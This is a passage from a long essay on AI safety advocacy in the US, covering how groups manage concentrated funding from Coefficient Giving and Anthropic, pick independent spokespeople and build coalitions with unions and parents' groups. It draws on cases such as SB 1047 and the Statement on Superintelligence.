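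Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the field's funding, counts Buterin with Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried in one small circle of effective altruist donors. In a post that *Test Information Space* reproduces, she complained that two earlier totals for the movement's AI spending, $500 million and $883 million, had left out the institute's $665 million. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. So roughly half the money she cites as evidence of a single funding network came from outside Coefficient.

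She has some grounds for grouping the donors, since Tallinn co-founded the institute. But people who give to the same cause don't necessarily take direction from each other. The institute can also argue that it already has Buterin's money, so he has less influence over it than a foundation that decides every two years whether to renew a grant. That is a good answer to the charge of control, but it does less to support the institute's claim to broad support, because one enormous gift can leave a group as reliant on a single donor as before.

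The Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and its interest in technology policy can be explained without effective altruism. Its money would help a group respond to a critic who objects to longtermism. But Omidyar is another technology billionaire and is known for supporting liberal causes, so a Republican aide may think the group has merely replaced one rich Democrat with another. A group that works mainly with Republicans would probably gain little from the change.

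Small donors don't bring the same associations, and none of them could threaten to close the group by withdrawing support, but it is hard to find enough of them. Raising $1.5 million in gifts of $100 takes 15,000 donors, and few AI policy groups are known to that many people. The easiest place to find them is the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers already care about the subject. Money raised there would answer the charge that a billionaire funds the group, but it would also strengthen the charge that the group is part of the effective altruism movement.

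### Anthropic's $40 million

AI companies can provide large sums quickly. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a lobbying nonprofit that supports AI safeguards and has links to three super PACs. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the nonprofit. Anthropic gave it another $20 million on 21 July.

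Advocates who take money from a company can be accused of serving its private gain, and Anthropic tried to answer that charge in the first announcement. It wrote that good AI governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That limit addresses the worry about start-ups, but a large company can still profit from a rule that it can meet more easily than its large rivals can. The July announcement was better evidence against the charge, because by then Anthropic wanted governments to have some way to block the release of dangerous models, which could one day include its own.

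Anthropic was less open about how the money could be used. In February, most of the press assumed it would go to candidates, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. Neither organization had corrected the coverage, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

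The February announcement contained no false statements, but it left out an important restriction on the gift. According to Transformer, the ambiguity probably helped Public First Action look like a match for Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores. If so, candidates may have been reassured by an election fund that was much smaller than they believed. Anthropic did better in July, when it put the restriction in the first paragraph.

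The restriction also raised the question of who was paying for the election ads. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors other than Anthropic. The group did not legally have to name those donors, and it declined to discuss them. This was awkward because it lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The criticism is hard to dismiss as hostile, since Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

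Six people had given to the super PACs directly, which made their names public. They included two Anthropic researchers and others with links to effective altruism. The largest individual donor, Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had given $500,000 to counter the AI industry's political spending. He told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard in Washington, but Leading the Future names all the donors to its super PAC, though it also funds a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors.

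By 30 June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had provided just under a quarter of the total, and its share would be below 40% even with the July gift. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in a tracker of political spending, nonetheless describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. Public First Action could easily rebut this by naming its other large donors. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how many of them work for Anthropic or hold its shares.

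Anthropic's restriction doesn't bind its executives either. In July 2026, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei had given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation. Greg Brockman likewise distinguishes his own donations to Leading the Future from OpenAI's official absence from the midterms, and advocates who find his distinction unconvincing can't expect Amodei's to convince many people.

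The gifts drew a new accusation, and critics kept making the old one. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) grouped Anthropic with OpenAI, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as "Big AI", a handful of companies and individuals that had given over $180 million to influence the midterms. From the right, Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* combined effective altruist donors with Anthropic's founders, investors and employees in one network. About $38 billion of its total is pledges not yet paid. The New York Post repeated the report's figures and quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs the nonprofit that Leading the Future funds. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's account deceptive.

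### Donors who could all lose money at once

More AI money is coming. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Months before the shares began trading, Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) had already labeled this money effective-altruist. If a group replaces a Coefficient grant with gifts from Anthropic's staff, reporters may treat the two as the same thing.

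Some of it will also pass through Coefficient, a favourite of Anthropic's executives according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That is accurate for now, since Moskovitz and Tuna have supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away, but it could become less accurate if Anthropic's founders choose Coefficient to distribute their fortunes.

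Donors who make their own decisions can still lose their money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn, like AI company employees, have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asked people who know the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose around 80% of their value within two years. One of them thought the chance was "not that low" and passed on an AI model's estimate of 10%. In such a crash, a group with grants from Coefficient, Tallinn's fund and a dozen Anthropic engineers could lose most of its income in one year, even though its funding page listed many donors. A grant from a family foundation with money in farmland would reduce that risk, even if it was only $200,000.

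### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for strong AI safety legislation. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the field's traditional donors had declined to keep funding the center and that it would have to close unless it found more money within 30 days. He thought the center had been doing important work well, and he warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make things harder for later advocates. The appeal failed, and the center shut down.

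The center was partly to blame, in part because it made mistakes in hiring. Its supporters also thought funders had set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy and preferred to pay for research. Grantmakers seldom explain publicly why they reject a group, so outsiders have heard mostly the center's side. The funders may have doubted its strategy or thought other groups would use the money better, and either would be a legitimate reason to say no.

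Whoever was right, the closure shows how risky it is to lack a main donor in such a concentrated field. When one funder provides about 70% of the money, a group that it rejects has few other places to go, and a month is not long enough to win over a foundation that has never thought about AI. If the $5 million group in the example lost its 80% donor, the remaining $1 million would cover less than two and a half months of its usual spending. With four truly independent donors, losing one would leave $3.75 million, and the group could survive by cutting a quarter of its budget.

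An advocacy group shouldn't turn down Coefficient's money just to escape the effective altruist label. Opponents would still cite the earlier grants, and the group might not last long enough to benefit from its independence. It makes more sense for the group to keep the grant, set a date for bringing Coefficient's share of its funding below half, and publish that share each year so others can see whether it is falling.

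### What funders are willing to support

Funders also have reputations to protect, which can limit whom they support. The clearest sign is Coefficient's remark in 2025 that some conservative groups which might do useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". It didn't give a reason. The couple behind Good Ventures may be concerned about their reputation, or they may not want to fund groups whose other views they oppose.

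Republican officials accuse the AI safety field of being a left-wing project, and Coefficient, its richest funder, is badly placed to support the right-of-centre groups that could best answer them. Coefficient therefore helps these groups find other donors, arguing that right-of-centre organisations benefit from "identifiably right-of-centre funders". This is sensible, but the conservative donor could seem to have been chosen for appearances if a reporter learned that Coefficient had made the introduction and the group hadn't mentioned it.

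There is less evidence that embarrassment about effective altruism itself has narrowed Coefficient's giving. Berger told Smith that the label has "a lot of baggage" and that being weird "is a cost". But he defended paying for causes that most voters would never support, and said that Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. There is also no public evidence that funders dropped the Center for AI Policy to protect their image. A funder would prefer research to advocacy if it feared looking like a lobby, but also if it doubted that lobbying Congress worked.

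## Choosing spokespeople from outside the movement

Opponents of an AI safety group will look up the history of whoever speaks for it. If the speaker came up through effective altruism, opponents can dismiss their warnings as what effective altruists always say, without discussing AI. They can't as easily dismiss a spokesperson who made their career and reputation outside the movement, at least until someone finds a tie to it.

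A Republican grandmother who warns about AI is unlike the typical effective altruist. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which about 70% of members leaned left, 69% were male, and the average age was 32.

### What an outsider adds

People recommend outsiders for several reasons that are easy to confuse. One is expertise in the subject. Another is independence, which means the speaker gains nothing from being believed and owes nothing to anyone who would gain. A third is shared identity, which means listeners see the speaker as one of their own. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, has more expertise than almost anyone, but a Baptist congregation in Texas may not see him as one of their own, while their pastor belongs to the group but lacks the expertise.

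Before choosing a spokesperson, an advocate should find out which quality the audience thinks the movement lacks, such as expertise or independence. An engineer can help persuade an aide who doubts that AI agents can escape their test environments. But if the aide objects that a billionaire is behind the whole campaign, an engineer on a grant from that billionaire makes things worse.

Independence matters because people learn little from a warning they would have heard anyway. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. She expects a lobbyist from an effective altruist group to warn her 95% of the time if AI is dangerous and 90% if it isn't, since warning people is the lobbyist's job. The lobbyist's warning should raise her estimate to only about 21%. She expects a retired admiral to warn her 30% of the time if AI is dangerous and 5% if it isn't,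 so his warning should raise her estimate to 60%.

The admiral loses nearly all of this advantage if the group sought him out. Suppose the group approached 50 admirals, each with the same odds, and brought her the one who agreed. Even if AI were harmless, the group would have a 92% chance of finding at least one admiral who agreed, so his visit should again move her to only about 21%. Outsiders who spoke up before anyone asked them are therefore much stronger evidence than recruits. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks, and no advocacy group had to persuade him.

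### Berinsky's experiments on unexpected sources

Some evidence on unexpected speakers comes from a study of a health care rumour. In 2009, opponents of President Obama's health care reforms spread a rumour that the law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested which rebuttals worked. In May 2010, Berinsky randomly assigned about 1,700 American adults to read one of four news stories he had constructed, or no story.

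The first story, headlined "Health Care Reform: Will There Be Death Panels?" in the *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform*, contained only the rumour. The second added a rebuttal from the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older Americans. The last two kept the rebuttal and added a quote from a politician who had helped draft the real provisions. One quoted Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman, and the other quoted Johnny Isakson, a Republican senator. Isakson was the unexpected source because his party was fighting the law. The table gives the share of people who rejected the rumour.

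| What people read | Everyone | Attentive readers | Attentive readers a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% |
| Rumour and non-partisan rebuttal | 57% | 60% | 51% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54% | 60% | 53% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58% | 69% | 58% |

Among attentive readers, meaning those who passed two checks on whether they were following the survey's instructions, the Republican's rebuttal did nine points better than the Democrat's or the one from non-partisan groups alone. People who recommend unexpected messengers usually have this result in mind, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the speaker's party made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the Republican and the Democrat would still appear about one time in seven. In the full sample, the three rebuttals did about equally well. A week later,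 the Republican's readers were no more likely to reject the rumour than people who had read nothing.

Support for the law itself differed more clearly. It was 48% among attentive readers who saw the Republican's rebuttal and 37% among those who saw the Democrat's. Someone whom readers expect to defend the law may correct a falsehood and still annoy them. Democrats also seemed to respond more to the Republican than to their own party's congressman, which would mean readers weren't just following their party, but the groups were too small to be sure.

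Berinsky ran a second experiment that autumn with 1,000 people. Of those who read the rumour with Isakson's reply, 60% rejected it, against 48% of those who read the rumour alone. Among those he reached again a month later, the figures were 55% and 47%. He also gave some readers a quiz that made them reread the rumour. Among readers who had seen no rebuttal, 42% of those who took the quiz rejected the rumour, compared with 54% of those who got an unrelated question. That difference just missed statistical significance, but it gives an outside speaker one more reason to talk about AI rather than open with "I'm no effective altruist".

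These findings only partly carry over to AI. Isakson was denying a claim that anyone could check by reading the law, while nobody can look up whether a future AI system will escape human control. Still, the findings suggest that a surprising speaker has a modest advantage that fades within weeks. A group that brings in a general for one press conference is probably wasting its money, and would do better with someone who will still be in the same job and taking calls months later.

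Berinsky also warns that authorities a group considers neutral may look partisan to others. In a 2009 poll he cites, 69% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in AARP on health care. A university or testing laboratory may look just as partisan to half of a committee.

### Scientists, security officials and former politicians

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the scientists AI safety groups cite most. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Both had been famous for years before they began warning about catastrophe, so it is implausible that they got the idea from a student effective altruism group. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks such fears are overblown, so a legislator who wants to defer to the experts has to choose which of them to trust.

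An outsider can also acquire ties to effective altruism later. LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, received early funding from Open Philanthropy. He can point out that he already held his views before the grant. But a group that introduces him as having no connection to effective altruism's funders would be wrong, and he would bear the consequences.

National security figures are most useful for answering the argument that regulation would make the US lose ground to China. According to Forlini, this fear is part of why the Trump administration opposes regulation. Someone who has spent a career weighing threats from rival states can speak with authority on whether slowing down is worth that risk, and a philosopher can't. Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser, has the right experience, but Republicans already expect her to disagree with Trump.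 They are less likely to expect that of a retired officer who served presidents of both parties. Neither is likely to know much about how AI models work, so they need an engineer to answer technical questions.

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, the former Democratic and Republican congressmen behind Public First Action, are a sensible pair of spokespeople because each can speak to his old colleagues as a peer. They know how a bill gets through committee and what worries a member in a close race. They are less convincing as independent advocates, because Anthropic gave their group $40 million. An opponent who thinks AI companies want regulation for profit will see two former politicians working for a company-funded group, and won't much care that neither is an effective altruist.

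Their side was doing well by the autumn of 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the industry-backed Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that AI safety committees had become a major source of campaign money. The two spokesmen probably deserve little credit for this, because voters already wanted AI regulation.

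### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter signed by an unusually wide range of people. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. They want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that companies will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

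The signatories asked only for a ban on building superintelligence for now. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, quotes its preamble, which acknowledges that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity. The signatories named no agency to enforce the ban and no test for deciding when a system counts as superintelligent. This vagueness makes the Statement nearly useless as a draft law, but it also explains how so many different people could sign it.

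More than 700 people had signed at launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, named Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. Susan Rice, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. By that evening the institute reported over 15,000 signatures, and its website later showed 134,015.

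The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The center is an ally of the institute, but it is hard to think of a broader group. Bannon's signature was probably the most valuable with Republicans. Like Isakson, he was opposing his own side's position, and nobody could take him for an effective altruist.

The Future of Life Institute listed the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post among the outlets that covered the launch. Fox's coverage mattered because its viewers seldom hear from AI safety groups. But the celebrities got much of the attention. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince before Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and a reader could understandably have taken it for a story about the royal family.

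No prominent critic seems to have made effective altruism the main objection to the Statement. Critics could easily have linked the Statement to effective altruism through Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, and Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, had used the label against the AI safety lobby only about a week before. Bloomberg called the organiser simply a nonprofit, and AFP described it as an NGO that campaigns against the dangers of AI.

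The range of signatories may well have kept the effective altruist label away. Another possible explanation is that the Statement didn't threaten anyone. No legislature was about to vote on it, and companies rarely spend money fighting a petition. The signatures also didn't protect anybody later. When the Trump administration turned on effective altruism in September 2026, it didn't have to explain why Bannon agreed with the people it was attacking.

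### Jacob Coxon and the publicist

Former employees of AI companies have seen what they are warning about, and speaking out often costs them money. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, before his shares vested, so he did not stand to profit from talking up its technology, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him and added that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

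Whether a source is unexpected depends on the audience. Hubinger's reply looks like a statement against interest, since companies expect their staff to defend them, but listeners who already believe David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture would have expected exactly that reply from Hubinger.

Coxon's posts drew 173 million views, and the attacks began almost immediately. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, one of which called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each spiked right after the resignation. Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, looked for accounts pushing these attacks, so his numbers can't measure how typical the attacks were, but the timing is still striking. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the AI industry or the White House, though some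 had no known links to either.

Opponents then found ties between Coxon and effective altruism. Goertzel wrote that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. Coxon also received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings, though Goertzel admits that he couldn't confirm the exact figure. If the figure is roughly right, Coxon had a link to the movement before he worked at any AI company, which weakens the story of a programmer who became alarmed by what he was building, though not his account of what he saw there.

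Two weeks after Coxon resigned, a second dispute began over who was helping him. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted a summary of a Pirate Wires story based on unnamed sources. The sources alleged that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. One source also alleged that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another prominent advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The conservative site RedState covered the story in Smith (2026), *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

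Even if the allegation about the interviews is true, it doesn't make Coxon a front. A 27-year-old with hundreds of interview requests needs help handling them, and a publicist who books interviews for someone with settled views is supporting an independent advocate. Pirate Wires' sources described help with scheduling, and nobody produced a script. A front is someone a group hires to deliver its message while hiding the arrangement. Whether a spokesperson fits that description depends on who decides what they say, whether they could contradict their backers without losing anything, and whether the audience knows about the help.

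The main problem is Coxon's denial. If he was already using the firm when he made it, his answer was evasive and made routine help look like a conspiracy. If he hired the firm later, his answer was true at the time, but he should have updated it. Pirate Wires would have had no scoop if he had said, "I wrote the posts myself, and a PR firm is handling my calls."

### Checks to make before recruiting someone

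A group should first find out what a potential spokesperson already thinks, then read what they have said in public over the past ten years. It is a good sign if they have raised the same worry before, in their own words, to an audience that didn't want to hear it. The group should also ask what they would refuse to support. Someone who can't name anything either hasn't thought about the subject or is telling the group what it wants to hear.

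A paid spokesperson can still be a good choice. In 2025 the center hired a national spokesperson and announced it in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. Anyone who hears Sherman's title will know that he works for the center. Payment is more of a problem when a spokesperson seems to speak only for himself. A retired general who takes $5,000 for a day of meetings with senators should tell them so at the start of each meeting, and the group should list the fee on its funding page. Paying his travel costs is harmless if he and the group both disclose it. A monthly retainer that stops when the general disagrees with the group is much worse than a single fee, because it gives him a reason to keep agreeing.

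Advocates need to take particular care with online creators, whose value as spokespeople lies almost entirely in the identity they share with their audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Frame Fellowship gathering in Berkeley where people who normally made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on explaining that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Teaching creators about a subject is legitimate, and journalism schools do it routinely. But someone who follows a creator for book recommendations will assume that she came to worry about AI on her own. If a safety group trained her, she should say so in the video, since few viewers will read her profile page.

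The group can give a speaker facts, check their claims and rehearse hostile questions with them, but the speaker should write the speech. If staff draft an op-ed for a pastor to sign, it will probably sound like the others they have drafted, and reporters do compare them. Drafts also stay on file, and one showing that staff wrote the pastor's op-ed would look terrible if the group had to hand it over in response to a subpoena like the one OpenAI sent Encode. A rough test is whether the speaker could take questions for half an hour without staff in the room.

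Finally, the group should look for ties as an opponent would, in grant databases, conference programmes and tax filings, and then ask the speaker about anything those records wouldn't show, such as a spouse's job or shares in an AI company. Even small ties matter, since Coxon's reported scholarship was modest and still became a central part of the case against him. The speaker should announce any tie themselves, preferably in the first interview. If a tie is so large that announcing it would undermine their introduction as an outsider, they aren't one, and the group should present them as something else.

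### When outsiders change the message

Many people who work on AI safety worry that outsiders will say the wrong thing. A security official may argue that America should build powerful AI first and secure it, while a religious leader may care more about chatbots that imitate friendship than about extinction. Bannon and Beck signed a call for prohibition, but many AI safety bills would only require developers to publish their safety plans. A group that brings a prohibitionist to a hearing on such a bill may confirm the suspicion that disclosure is only the first step toward a ban.

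The Future of Life Institute's language shows how the emphasis can shift. In March 2026, five months after the Statement, it published a Pro-Human AI Declaration. The institute's summary covers machines taking over people's roles, power concentrating in unaccountable institutions, and the protection of dignity and liberty, but doesn't mention extinction. A researcher who took up the subject because of extinction might feel that the cause now belonged to other people.

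Some critics would welcome spokespeople from outside the movement. Williams thinks effective altruists are too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead opposition to the industry instead. Outsiders who only repeated the movement's arguments would not address his objection.

A speaker who never departs from the group's message gives an opponent good reason to suspect a script. Disagreement is some of the best evidence of independence an audience can get. It also does less damage than worried insiders fear if the group asks each speaker to endorse one specific provision and lets them give their own reasons. A bishop and a cryptographer can both want AI companies to report dangerous failures, the bishop because he thinks people have souls and the cryptographer because she has seen how badly companies handle security flaws.

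This doesn't work when the disagreement is about the provision itself. If the security official wants military models exempted from the reporting rule and the group thinks those models are the most dangerous, the group has to argue with him before the hearing. If it can't persuade him, it should find another speaker. Editing his testimony would make him the front that critics were looking for.

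## Building coalitions with labour, parents, churches and conservatives

A union can do more for a campaign than a single endorser such as a retired general, because it has members in a legislator's district, a lobbyist who already knows the committee's staff, and money that didn't come from Coefficient Giving. It may also have its own reason to care about AI, which helps most when opponents call the campaign effective altruist. Likewise, a mother who wants AI rules because of what social media did to her daughter doesn't have to defend effective altruism, and may never have heard of it.

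A partner's name on a letter brings few of these benefits by itself. An aide who sees a union on the letterhead can phone its local office and ask what the bill does. If nobody there knows, the safety group loses some of the aide's trust.

### Terms to settle before the first letter

Coalition partners first have to decide what to ask for. A single narrow demand, such as deleting one clause, lets groups work together even if they disagree about everything else. A package of demands gives each partner something of its own, which makes partners more likely to stay when the campaign gets difficult, but each added demand also brings new opponents.

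Coalitions also need a rule for amendments, because legislators often propose changes late at night and want an answer by morning. If every partner can veto every change, the most stubborn one controls the coalition's position, but if the safety group decides alone, the other partners have no real say. A reasonable compromise is to give each partner a veto over changes to the provision it joined to support, and to let it publicly leave the coalition over any other change.

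A safety group has good reason to let a nurse or a pastor speak first at a press conference. But it should still appear on the list of organisers, even in tenth place, because a reporter who discovers that it was left off has a story.

The partners should also publish who pays for joint work such as websites, polls and travel. A note at the foot of a letter might read: "Six groups wrote this letter. One of them, an AI safety nonprofit, paid for the website and gave the parents' group $50,000 this year." The note should mention the grant even if it was for something else, because critics will connect the two. Most churches are charities and face the usual limits on lobbying, so a denomination may gladly sign a letter but be unable to help pay for the ads.

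### Who joined the SB 1047 campaign

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm came from the AI safety field. Encode Justice, now Encode AI, was a youth group founded by teenagers, and Economic Security California Action was a progressive group that wanted the public to share the benefits of AI. Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, joked that this last group "isn't part of our conspiracy".

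In return for joining, Economic Security got provisions in the bill that addressed its own concerns. The bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and an early version would also have required cloud companies to publish fair prices. The group argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and models that smaller firms needed, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an early analysis of the bill by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, praised CalCompute although it opposed the bill.

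The rest of the early support was much narrower. The committee's analysis listed 41 supporters, including the sponsors, and most were AI safety organisations, start-ups and investors. Two were AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT. The only union was a district council of ironworkers. An opponent could have used this list to portray the bill as an effective altruist project.

By the end of September the list had changed a lot. The three sponsors' press release on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), named the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and the Latino Community Foundation, among others. Several of the newcomers explained their positions in letters to Governor Gavin Newsom.

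| Partner | Part in the campaign | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | The power of a few large technology companies |
| SAG-AFTRA | Letter, September 2024 | Members' experience of deepfakes and stolen likenesses |
| NOW | Letter, September 2024 | Disasters would fall hardest on women and other vulnerable groups |
| Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women | Letter, September 2024 | The harm social media had done before anyone regulated it |
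| ParentsTogether Action | Letter, 17 September 2024 | Parents always having to catch up with new threats |

The actors and the women's groups wrote after the legislature had passed the bill in late August, by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, so only Newsom was left to persuade. NOW could appeal to him in a way no safety group could. Its president, Christian Nunes, reminded him that his record on reproductive rights and equal pay was one reason women had voted for him, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024).

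Newsom also had ties to the bill's opponents. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, an investor who reportedly lobbied against it. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall attempt in 2021 and organised other technology donors to do the same. Whether that swayed Newsom is speculation. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He could have raised the same objection to a bill with no ties to effective altruism, so his veto is poor evidence about the label's effect.

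### Whether the coverage changed

Before the actors joined, AI safety advocates had to argue for the bill themselves. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, told KQED that many eminent scientists were worried and that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible. The second point suggests that he already expected listeners to think the bill's supporters were eccentric.

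By late September, *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* was describing the dispute as Hollywood "squaring off against Silicon Valley". More than 125 people from the film and television industry had just published an open letter supporting the bill. The press had already presented Silicon Valley as the bill's opponent in August, when The Markup (2024) ran the headline *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill*. Hollywood's place on the other side was new. A handful of articles can't show that reporters used the effective altruist label less, but the actors did give them another way to tell the story.

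A determined critic could still have found links between the new coalition and effective altruism. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who supported the bill, is a long-time effective altruist and is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman. In the press release, the sponsors openly listed a single Center for AI Safety address for requesting interviews with professors, former OpenAI staff and SAG-AFTRA's leaders, which is ordinary press practice. In *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, campaigners thanked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for writing to Newsom. The sponsors said that more than 4,000 supporters had called his office in September, but didn't say how many came from the movement.

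The sponsors also stretched the idea of a coalition by counting "the California legislature" and "77% of California voters" as members. According to Astral Codex Ten, a poll with wording agreed on by both supporters and opponents of the bill found 62% of Californians in favour and 25% against. The sponsors could have cited that comfortable lead instead without weakening their case.

### The charge of borrowing other people's causes

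Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, thought the actors had joined because they would support anything that hurt AI. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wrote that Encode had recruited more than 100 SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some of them dismissed it. He warned safety advocates against "an unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders".

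Ball was partly right. Astral Codex Ten itself said that SAG-AFTRA's letter made the union sound willing to back almost any bill against AI, however distant from its own concerns. The bill did nothing about deepfakes or the copying of actors' voices, though the union was also backing other bills that did.

The partners didn't think anyone had co-opted their causes. SAG-AFTRA wrote that its members knew "all too well" the dangers of AI and called the bill "a measured first step". It also discussed the risks the bill addressed, including cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons development. Nunes told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Valerie McGinty, founder of Fund Her, said her group had seen how hard it was to undo the harm of social media and didn't want to be "stuck playing catch up again". ParentsTogether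 Action (2024), speaking as parents tired of cleaning up other people's messes, made almost the same argument.

These are good reasons to support a law that requires precautions before a disaster. A person can support such a law without agreeing with the safety groups about which disaster is most likely. Ball's criticism would be much stronger if the groups had told the actors that SB 1047 would protect their voices, but he gave no evidence that they had.

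A fairer complaint is that safety groups may get help from their coalition partners without giving any back. In September 2025 Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Parents Television and Media Council were among the children's groups that signed Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which compared AI to social media in the years when it had "run unregulated over our children". SB 53 is mainly about transparency, so its direct benefit to children is probably modest. A safety group that asks parents' groups to sign such a letter should be ready to have its own staff work on a bill about chatbots and teenagers in return.

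Economic Security California Action is the best example of a partner that stayed in the coalition while keeping its own reasons for joining. It sponsored SB 53 with Encode and the Secure AI Project, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded support for the bill from labour, civil society, AI safety groups and Anthropic.

### The Senate removes the moratorium

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Opponents of this moratorium each only had to want to keep a particular state law, or the power to pass one, so they didn't have to agree on what AI rules should contain.

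State officials were the first and largest group to object to the moratorium on state AI enforcement. More than 260 state legislators signed one protest, according to StateScoop. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reported that 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states had opposed the moratorium by the time of the Senate vote. The Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it, according to CalMatters (2025). More than 100 consumer and children's groups asked Congress to drop it.

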